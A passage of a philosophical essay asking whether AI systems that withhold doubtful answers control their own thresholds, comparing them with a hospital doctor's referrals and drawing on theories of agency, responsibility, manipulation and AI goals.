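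Neither process needs feedback on whether the last answer was right, whereas Gibbs and Candès's rule does. In a laboratory where tones come at random, tracking only adds mistakes. The listener probably doesn't notice these adjustments, like the participants in Han and Dobbins's experiment, whose answers were their own although they hadn't adjusted the criterion themselves. If version D's threshold moves after each answer, that alone is no better evidence that the system is in charge.

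Other theories describe how people learn a criterion from reward. In Ido Erev's *Signal Detection by Human Observers* (1998), a person chooses among a set of possible cut-offs and becomes more likely to reuse one that has been rewarded. People can also learn how much evidence to gather before they answer. For example, someone might be right 80 percent of the time if she answers after half a second and 95 percent if she takes a second and a half. If each correct answer earns one reward and there is a one-second pause between questions, she earns 32 rewards a minute by answering quickly and about 23 by answering slowly. With a ten-second pause, she earns 4.6 by answering quickly and 5.0 by answering slowly. In *Acquisition of Decision Making Criteria* (2011), Fuat Balcı and colleagues gave people long practice at this kind of decision. Participants at first favoured accuracy at the expense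 of reward, but with practice they came much closer to the policy that earned the most.

A language model's temperature controls how randomly it picks its words. According to *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), temperature can change which answer the model produces, so adjusting it affects the model's accuracy as well as its criterion for answering.

### The regress

Every rule for adjusting a threshold has settings of its own. Gibbs and Candès's rule needs a target and a step size. They show that, in theory, the step size should be larger when the ideal working value changes faster. An engineer could add a second rule that estimates how fast the value is changing and sets the step size, but that rule would need a setting too, such as how many recent predictions to use. If a third rule chose that number, something would have to fix that rule's settings.

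Brains also have settings that control how their thresholds change. In Treisman and Williams's theory, these settings determine how far each trial moves the criterion and how quickly the effect fades. In Erev's, they determine which cut-offs are available and how strongly a reward counts. Genes and upbringing presumably fixed these settings, perhaps with help from earlier learning, which had settings too. A system that chose its own target would also need some basis for choosing. If it chose a target of one mistake in 100 for hospitals because it gave great weight to avoiding harm to patients, we could ask where that weight came from.

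No finite system can own its control if that requires it to have set the threshold, the rule it used to set the threshold, the rule it used to set that rule, and so on without end. The philosopher Galen Strawson has used a regress of this form to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do, since what we do depends on the way we are, and we did not make ourselves that way. Someone who accepts the argument can consistently deny that version D owns its control, but must also deny that the students who left questions blank own theirs.

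The demand is more plausibly too strong. The students did not choose how cautious a fine would make them, and we still treat the blanks they leave as theirs. If the demand is too strong, adding levels of adjustment can't be what makes control a system's own, though it does make the system less dependent on its makers. A system with a fixed threshold needs help when the penalty changes or when its confidence becomes inaccurate. One that recalculates its threshold can deal with a new penalty, and one that learns from mistakes can deal with inaccurate confidence. A system with both abilities can run longer without an engineer. This independence comes in degrees, and no particular number of levels obviously makes the control the system's own.

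### Regulation from within

One way to stop the regress, from the philosophy of biology, is to ask what produces and maintains the regulator instead of who chose its settings. In *Biological Regulation* (2016), Leonardo Bich, Matteo Mossio, Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno start from the fact that a living cell continually makes its own parts, including its membrane and enzymes. They argue that regulation requires a dedicated subsystem that responds to changes and modifies this production. The subsystem must operate partly independently of the processes it controls, and the cell must make and maintain it.

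Their examples include how some bacteria digest lactose, the sugar in milk. Without lactose, a protein called a repressor sits on the bacterium's DNA and blocks the genes for the enzymes that digest lactose. When lactose arrives, a substance made from it binds to the repressor, which lets go of the DNA, and the cell starts making the enzymes. The cell makes the repressor, and the repressor helps keep the cell alive by stopping it from making enzymes it doesn't need.

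Evolution, not the bacterium, fixed how sensitive the repressor is to lactose. On this account, the regulation still belongs to the bacterium as long as the cell and its regulator keep each other going. The regress ends in that present cycle of production. The account also avoids the swampman problem for theories based on learning, since a cell that formed by chance could regulate itself as soon as it was making its own parts.

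Version D meets some of these conditions. Its rule for changing the threshold is a dedicated part, separate from the process that produces answers. But the quiz system does not make or repair that rule, and the rule does not help keep the system in existence. Engineers wrote the code, and other people run the computers and pay for the electricity.

One objection to this account is that it excludes every present machine by definition. No AI system makes its own chips or maintains its own power supply, so a thermostat and the most adaptable language model would get the same verdict, whatever use either made of its confidence. The account also includes too much for the present purpose. It would count a bacterium's response to lactose and a listener's unnoticed shifts of criterion as their own regulation, though neither is the kind of control people have in mind when they ask whether a system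 is in charge of its answers.

A defender can reply that the account excludes present machines because they lack something future machines might have. Any sensible definition of flight in 1700 excluded every machine, and the definition wasn't defective for that reason. A robot that built and repaired its own controller, and depended on that controller to keep working, could qualify. Bich and colleagues were also explaining what makes regulation biological, so it is no objection that bacteria qualify. This defends the account well as biology, but it doesn't explain why a system should have to make its own parts to withhold a doubtful answer. A person with an artificial heart valve already depends on a part she can't make or repair. If her brain one day relied on an implant, it would be odd to conclude from the implant's origin alone that she no longer decided which exam questions to leave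 blank.

A weaker requirement, that a system produce and maintain its regulator but not necessarily its hardware, would separate some machines from others. A language model with access to its own wrapper could meet it by writing the rule that adjusts its threshold, testing the rule against past mistakes and rewriting it when it stops working. In version D, engineers would have to do that work. But the model would judge the rule by standards that came from its training or instructions, so the regress returns. The bacterium escapes the regress because its regulator helps keep it alive, whereas the model's continued running doesn't depend on how good its rule is. For the model to escape it in the same way, its survival would have to depend on how well its threshold worked, which would give it something like a stake in the outcome.

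## Must the system accept the threshold or have a stake in it?

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent must have a stake in the outcome for its control to be its own. Some think guiding one's own actions is enough, while others think the agent must accept the standard or respond to reasons. Most of this work is about people, so the easiest case to start with is a person who applies a threshold that someone else chose.

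### A doctor and a hospital's rule

Suppose a hospital requires its doctors to refer a patient to a specialist unless they are more than 95 percent sure that the symptom is harmless. A committee chose this threshold before one of the doctors joined. Her referrals are a kind of abstention, since she passes the question to someone else. The rule fits payoffs of 1 for sending a healthy patient home, −19 for sending an ill one home and 0 for a referral, because sending a patient home then beats a referral on average only if the chance that the patient is healthy is above 19/20, or 95 percent.

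On most days she applies the rule without thinking about the number. One day she sees a sailor whose symptom she is 96 percent sure is harmless. The rule lets her send him home, which scores 0.96 − 0.04 × 19 = 0.2 on average. But he leaves tomorrow for six months at sea, so nobody would catch a mistake at a second visit. If that makes a mistake twice as bad, the penalty rises from 19 to 38, the best threshold is about 0.974, and sending him home scores −0.56 on average. She refers him and writes to the committee to suggest an exception for patients who can't come back.

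Few people would deny that she referred the sailor herself. Her routine referrals also seem to be her own, although she only applied the committee's number. Philosophers disagree about what makes them hers, and therefore about what the quiz systems lack.

### Guidance and acceptance

Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978) explains action by what goes on during a movement, whereas most theories look to its causes. For Frankfurt, a movement is an action if the agent guides it, meaning roughly that the agent would correct its course if something interfered. A spider guides its legs when it walks, but not when a boy moves them with strings. The spider needs no self-awareness to guide them, but it must make the corrections itself. When a person's pupils widen in fading light, the movement serves a purpose, but a mechanism in the eye makes the adjustment, not the person.

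A person can guide something without doing anything. Frankfurt imagines a driver, whom Carter names Al, coasting downhill and content with the car's speed and direction. Al may never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to step in. The doctor's routine referrals are similar. She might work for ten years without meeting a patient like the sailor, but she would depart from the rule if she did. She might be glad of a fixed number because she doesn't trust her own judgment at the end of a night shift. Wheeler makes a related point in *Autonomy*. Tennis players who spin a racquet to decide who serves give up control on purpose, which can be rational.

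Version A's wrapper resembles the pupil. It reacts when the model's confidence falls, but the model doesn't guide the reaction and couldn't step in if the cut-off produced a silly result. Frankfurt's account, like Dennett's, takes for granted what counts as one agent, so it doesn't settle whether the wrapper and model together guide the answers.

In version B, the model does the withholding, and whether it guides its abstentions depends on whether they still follow the threshold when conditions vary. Moon's small models did badly on this test because their abstentions hardly followed the stated threshold. Version C would do better if its abstentions followed its confidence even on unfamiliar questions. Version D corrects its threshold as well as its answers, but pupils also correct themselves.

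Frankfurt had set a higher standard in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants not to act on the craving, so when he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he does not want to act on. Frankfurt calls a creature a "wanton" if it has no preference about which of its desires moves it, and he counts very young children and all nonhuman animals as wantons. On this view, a person acts with a free will when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by.

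The doctor can accept a rule without agreeing with it. She might think 97 percent would be a better threshold, yet accept 95 because she believes patients do best when every doctor uses the same number. Her referrals seem as much her own as those of a colleague who thinks 95 is perfect. Another colleague doesn't care what the number is and applies the rule routinely. We may think less of him, but he still referred his patients. Acceptance therefore seems to affect how fully someone stands behind an act, not whether the act is their own.

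The model in version A never receives the number, so it can't accept or reject it. Version C is at most a wanton, like Hampton's monkeys if Frankfurt is right about animals. But a wanton still acts, so version C's abstentions could be its own even if it doesn't accept the threshold. A stronger objection is that version C may have no desires at all, in which case it isn't even a wanton.

Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) raised a well-known problem for Frankfurt. A desire about a desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the person. If it needs the approval of a third desire, the result is a regress like the one for rules that set thresholds. Frankfurt later answered that the series can end when a person is satisfied, meaning she has no inclination to change. He added that the satisfaction must come from some appreciation of her own condition, which excludes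 a thermostat. The quiz system also has no inclination to change its 0.8 threshold, but this is because it has never considered doing so.

### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask what kind of control moral responsibility requires. They imagine a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. The learner steers to the right, and the instructor, who wanted her to go that way, does nothing. He would have overridden her if she had tried to turn left, so she couldn't have made the car go anywhere else, but she did steer it to the right. By the same reasoning, an engineer who could overwrite a system's threshold at any moment doesn't reduce the system's control as long as she leaves the threshold alone.

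Fischer and Ravizza set two conditions for this kind of control. One is that the process behind the act responds to reasons. The person must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand, including some moral reasons, and there must be some circumstances in which she would act on a good reason to do otherwise. The doctor meets this condition. If she made an exception for a patient leaving for six months but not for one leaving for a year, we would struggle to see what she took the reason to be.

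The wrapper in version A responds to a single number, so telling it about the sailor would change nothing. Version D responds to a new penalty or a run of mistakes, but only because its engineers anticipated them. Version B can respond to the widest range of reasons, since people can give it reasons in words that nobody planned for. GPT-5 met part of the condition when it moved its criterion away from whichever answer the prompt described as risky. Models whose criterion moved with the order of the answer options did worse. The demand for moral reasons comes from Fischer and Ravizza's interest in blame, and someone who only wants to know whether a system controls its answers could drop it.

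The other condition is that the process is the agent's own, and she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. She must see herself as an agent whose choices affect the world, and as a fair target for praise and blame when she acts from that process. She must also base this view on evidence. Children acquire this view partly from how adults react to what they do, and the doctor acquired the professional version when senior colleagues held her to account for her decisions.

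The demand for evidence excludes someone in whom a scientist has electronically implanted the belief. It would probably also exclude a language model whose developers had trained it to write "I take responsibility for my answers". The model would write this because of the training, and might never have encountered the consequences of an answer. A model that kept a record of its abstentions, learned what followed from them and changed its policy would have better grounds for the claim, though it would still be uncertain whether the model saw itself as anything.

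Taking responsibility seems too demanding as a test of who withheld an answer. A student who sincerely believes that nobody is ever responsible for anything would fail this test, but if she leaves an exam question blank, she is still the one who left it blank. Requiring a response to reasons is more useful here because it concerns how the decision is made.

### Having something at stake

Pim Haselager's *Robotics, Philosophy and the Problems of Autonomy* (2005) begins by noting that roboticists call a machine autonomous if it can do a task without help, whereas philosophers usually mean that an agent chooses its own goals. Haselager thinks this leaves out what makes a goal a system's own, whether or not the system chose it. His answer is the body's continuing effort to keep itself stable. An animal never chose to need food, but finding food is its own goal because its body breaks down without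 food.

This would give a threshold a different basis from any in the quiz. Suppose a robot searches for charging points, gaining 1 unit of charge from a successful trip and losing 4 on a failed one. With a nearly full battery, its best threshold for setting out is 0.8, as in the quiz. With only 4 units left, a failed trip would leave it unable to move, so if waiting uses no charge, it should be much surer before it goes. The robot's own condition has raised the penalty for failure, without anyone announcing a higher one.

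None of the four quiz systems is like this. They keep running whatever they score, unless somebody decides otherwise. Making that decision depend on the score wouldn't be enough. A model that developers keep because guessing made it look more accurate survives because of its low threshold, but it did nothing to keep itself going. Haselager's view, like the biological view of regulation from within, requires the system to do that itself.

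The doctor is a problem for the view that control requires a stake, because the penalties of 19 and 38 measure harm to the sailor, not to her. A defender can reply that she cares about her patients, and that only a creature that can itself be harmed could care about anything. That may be true, but it explains how she came to care without making her own welfare part of the decision. The clerk held back doubtful drafts without caring what happened to the letters. A stake seems to explain why a result matters to someone better than it explains who brought it about.

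| | Guides the abstention | Accepts the threshold | Responds to reasons | Has a stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | Yes | Usually | Yes | Through caring about patients |
| The model in version A | No | Never receives it | Not in abstaining | No |
| The model in version B | If it follows the instruction reliably | No good evidence | Partly, in some models | No |
| The model in version C | If abstention follows its confidence | No | To those that mattered in training | No |
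| Version D | Depends on which part does the adjusting | No | To those its rule covers | No |

### Does a designer's intention take the control away?

We can test whether a designer's intention matters by considering imaginary people whom someone designed. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Alfred Mele describes a goddess, Diana, who wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, meaning that its past and its laws fix everything that happens, and she knows enough to predict it all. She assembles a fertilised egg that will grow into a man called Ernie, who in thirty years will judge it best to bring that event about and will do so. Ernie is thoughtful and self-controlled, and he never learns about Diana.

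Many people feel that Ernie does not act freely. A man who grew from an identical egg, conceived in the usual way in the same kind of universe, would think and act just as Ernie does. If the origin of the egg makes no relevant difference, that man isn't free either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic universe. Mele presents this argument without endorsing its conclusion.

Derk Pereboom reaches the conclusion by smaller steps in *Living without Free Will* (2001). A man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons, in four versions of the story:

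1. Neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain directly while he reasons.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
3. Strict training at home and in his community made him selfish before he could resist it.
4. He grew up normally in a deterministic universe.

In all four cases, Plum meets the main conditions for moral responsibility that philosophers such as Frankfurt, Fischer and Ravizza have proposed. Pereboom thinks that Plum is not responsible in the first case, and that nothing that changes from one case to the next could make him responsible. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth.

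In the quiz, an engineer who reset the threshold before each question to get the answer she wanted would be like the neuroscientists in the first case. An engineer who set it to 0.8 at the start is like those in the second, and version C's training is roughly like the upbringing in the third.

One reply is that such cases prove too much, since they would also imply that in a deterministic universe, students who leave exam questions blank lack control. Michael McKenna (2008) runs Pereboom's steps in reverse. Plum in the fourth case looks like an ordinary adult who may well be responsible, so if nothing relevant changes between the cases, the manipulated Plum may be responsible too.

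Pereboom accepts the result that his critics find excessive. He holds that nobody deserves blame simply for having done wrong, but he doesn't deny that people deliberate, act and can change. This saves the argument by limiting it to blame, so it gives no reason to doubt that Plum, at least in the last three cases, weighed his options and killed White himself. The first case is less clear, because critics doubted that Plum acted at all if the scientists controlled him from moment to moment. Pereboom later changed the story so that they press a button once, before Plum begins to reason. The engineer who resets the threshold for every question likewise leaves the system little to do, and on Dennett's definition she is the one in control.

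Pereboom also considers replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by chance and has the same effects on Plum's brain. His verdict does not change, so the scientists' intention can't have produced it. Anyone who thinks that upbringing doesn't take away people's control therefore needs some further reason to say that an engineer's intention takes away a machine's control. Diana is also an extreme designer, since she foresees everything Ernie will do. An engineer who sets a penalty of 4 doesn't know which poets the model will decline to discuss, so she is more like parents who want a careful child.

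A designer can take control away from a system by overwriting values or policies it already has. In an earlier book, *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele describes Beth, a philosopher less devoted to work than her colleague Ann. Beth's dean has brainwashers secretly replace her values overnight with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann for the same reasons, but her long hours seem less her own, because the brainwashers removed her old values and bypassed her ability to judge the new ones. If a model had learned to withhold doubtful drug doses, for reasons that showed in its behaviour, and its developers then retrained it to answer at 10 percent confidence, the case would resemble Beth's. Training a model that had no such policy to begin with would be closer to upbringing than to brainwashing.

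### Whose goals does an AI system pursue?

Writers on AI disagree about how much a designer's goal matters. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, holds that we cannot properly describe what an AI system does without referring to the goals of the people behind it. She grants AI systems minimal agency, which requires only that something distinct from its surroundings acts on its own according to a goal or norm. But she argues that the goal belongs to the people who research, design and approve the system, and that the system can set only sub-goals that help achieve that goal.

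Popa's main example is close to a designer-set threshold. A program monitors a user's mental health, and when the information is ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm and advise accordingly. Popa points out that the program's workings alone can't explain this caution, which makes sense because the designers want people to seek help. Her broader aim is to answer Andreas Matthias's argument that there may be nobody who is fairly responsible for what a learning machine does, because nobody controls each step. She replies that this responsibility gap appears only when people leave human goals out of the description.

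Popa is persuasive about responsibility. If the hospital's committee had chosen a reckless threshold, it would have to answer for the choice, even though the doctor made each referral. But the same comparison shows that the committee can be responsible while the doctor is in control. Popa also contrasts living things, whose goals come from nature and nurture, with AI, whose goals come from programming and training. Ernie is a counterexample, because he has purposes of his own even though Diana has a purpose for him. So the fact that a designer had a purpose for a system doesn't show that the system has none of its own. Popa needs a separate argument for that conclusion, and Haselager's point about the body might supply one.

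Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people still specify most of the goals of AI agents, which are free only to form plans and sub-goals. They do not think this limit is essential to agency, since people and other natural agents also revise their final goals.

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that a machine could do the same. He is replying to a view he finds in the work of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, that a rational agent judges every action by its final goal. On this view, the agent will never choose to change its final goal, because doing so would make that goal less likely to be achieved. Bostrom's example is an AI whose final goal is to make paper clips, and which turns the whole universe into them.

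Totschnig objects first that what a goal means to an agent depends on what the agent believes about the world. Once no paper and no people are left, it is doubtful whether a bent piece of wire is still a paper clip. Similarly, in the quiz, a poet born in Moscow in 1821 has two birthdays, twelve days apart, because Russia used an older calendar. If a model came to accept either date as right, its confidence in an answer might rise from 0.5 to 0.9. It would then give the answer, even though its threshold was still 0.8.

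His second objection is that an AI with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal needs the support of some value, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. He regards this argument as incontrovertible, but an agent might understand that its goal lacks any justification and be unmoved, as a person can understand the rules of a religion without following them. Totschnig claims only that such a change of goals is possible in general, and says that today's systems, such as self-driving cars, can't make it.

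Dennis (2020), a computer scientist, replies in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* that no agent has a perfect model of the world, so an agent might take an action that changed its final goal without predicting that it would. She also doubts that full autonomy requires changing the final goal. A system with the fixed goal of serving humanity could start making paper clips and stop once there were enough, and many people would call that autonomous. She adds that people might impose a system's values on it, but leaves it unclear whether Totschnig would accept such values as the system's own.

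The disagreement about final goals matters less for thresholds than it seems to, because a threshold of 0.8 is a means to scoring points. An agent that could never revise its final goal would still have good reason to abandon the 0.8 threshold when the penalty rose to 10. So a system could question its threshold without having the full autonomy that Totschnig describes. The sailor's doctor does something similar when she makes an exception that serves what the committee wanted. She would be going further if she decided that the hospital cared too much about saving money and too little about patients. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want machines that can also reason about whether the ends people give them are good, but they do not claim that such machines would have autonomy in Kant's sense.

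### Questioning a threshold and writing about one

A chatbot can write a paragraph against the 95 percent rule whenever someone asks for one, but producing that text isn't enough to count as questioning the rule. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, give one account of what is missing. They define an autonomous action as behaviour that we can explain by its causes and can also reasonably explain by the agent's own coherent reasons, and they reject the common idea that autonomy means independence from human control. A hiccup has only causes, while holding one's breath to stop the hiccups also has a reason, even if it is a poor one.

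On this view, the doctor can act autonomously while applying the committee's number, since she has reasons for applying it. The quiz systems do not meet Hooker and Kim's standard, which requires a machine to form its own plans of action and supply the reasons for them. They say a neural network's output is a cause of a robot's behaviour, not a reason for it. They do not require feelings or sympathy, so they would reject the idea that a machine needs a stake.

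They also think that reasons must pass a test of consistency. The agent has to be able to believe that her reason would still work if everyone with the same reason acted on it. Suppose the doctor is 96 percent sure about a patient but refers him to get him ahead of other doctors' patients in the queue. If every doctor did this, nobody would get ahead, so her reason fails the test. Her reason for referring the sailor passes, because the referral would still protect him if every doctor did the same for patients going to sea. Hooker and Kim conclude that unethical behaviour is not autonomous action. That is hard to accept, since the committee could rightly ask the doctor why she moved her patient up the queue, and she could tell them.

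Hooker and Kim's remark about neural networks also needs qualifying. Brain states cause the doctor's behaviour, and they don't take this to exclude reasons, so a network's output causing a robot's behaviour can't exclude them either. The important question is whether the reason a system gives influenced what it did, because a model can write an excellent reason after making a decision on other grounds.

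To look for that influence, researchers could give a referral system the 95 percent rule and 100 pairs of cases, without asking it about the rule. In one case of each pair, the patient is about to go to sea for six months, and in the other, the patient's brother is. If the system made an exception for 70 of the departing patients and 5 of those with departing brothers, it would be responding to the reason. If the numbers were 70 and 65, it would be reacting to any mention of a long voyage.

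The researchers should also include a reason to lower the threshold. For some patients, the specialist's test is risky. If referring such a patient scores −1 instead of 0, the best threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90. A doctor who is 92 percent confident should then send him home, because her average score would be −0.6, which is better than −1. A system that had learned only to be cautious when a case sounds serious would refer him.

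Conversation gives weaker evidence, but it can still be useful. If a model objects to the 95 percent rule when the user hints that it is too low, and defends it when the user hints that it is right, the hint explains the objection. A hint wouldn't make the doctor drop her complaint, but a good answer should. For example, the committee might tell her that ships' doctors already examine departing sailors. A model that dropped its objection after a relevant answer like this, but kept it after an irrelevant one, would be treating the objection as a claim that could be wrong.

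A doctor or a system can question a threshold while still obeying it. The doctor could have sent the sailor home under the rule and still written her letter. A referral system would be questioning its threshold in the same way if it kept to 95 percent but, without prompting, flagged the sailor's case to the committee and gave its actual reason for doing so. In version A, the model could do this only if somebody told it about the 0.90 and gave it a way to reach the engineers.
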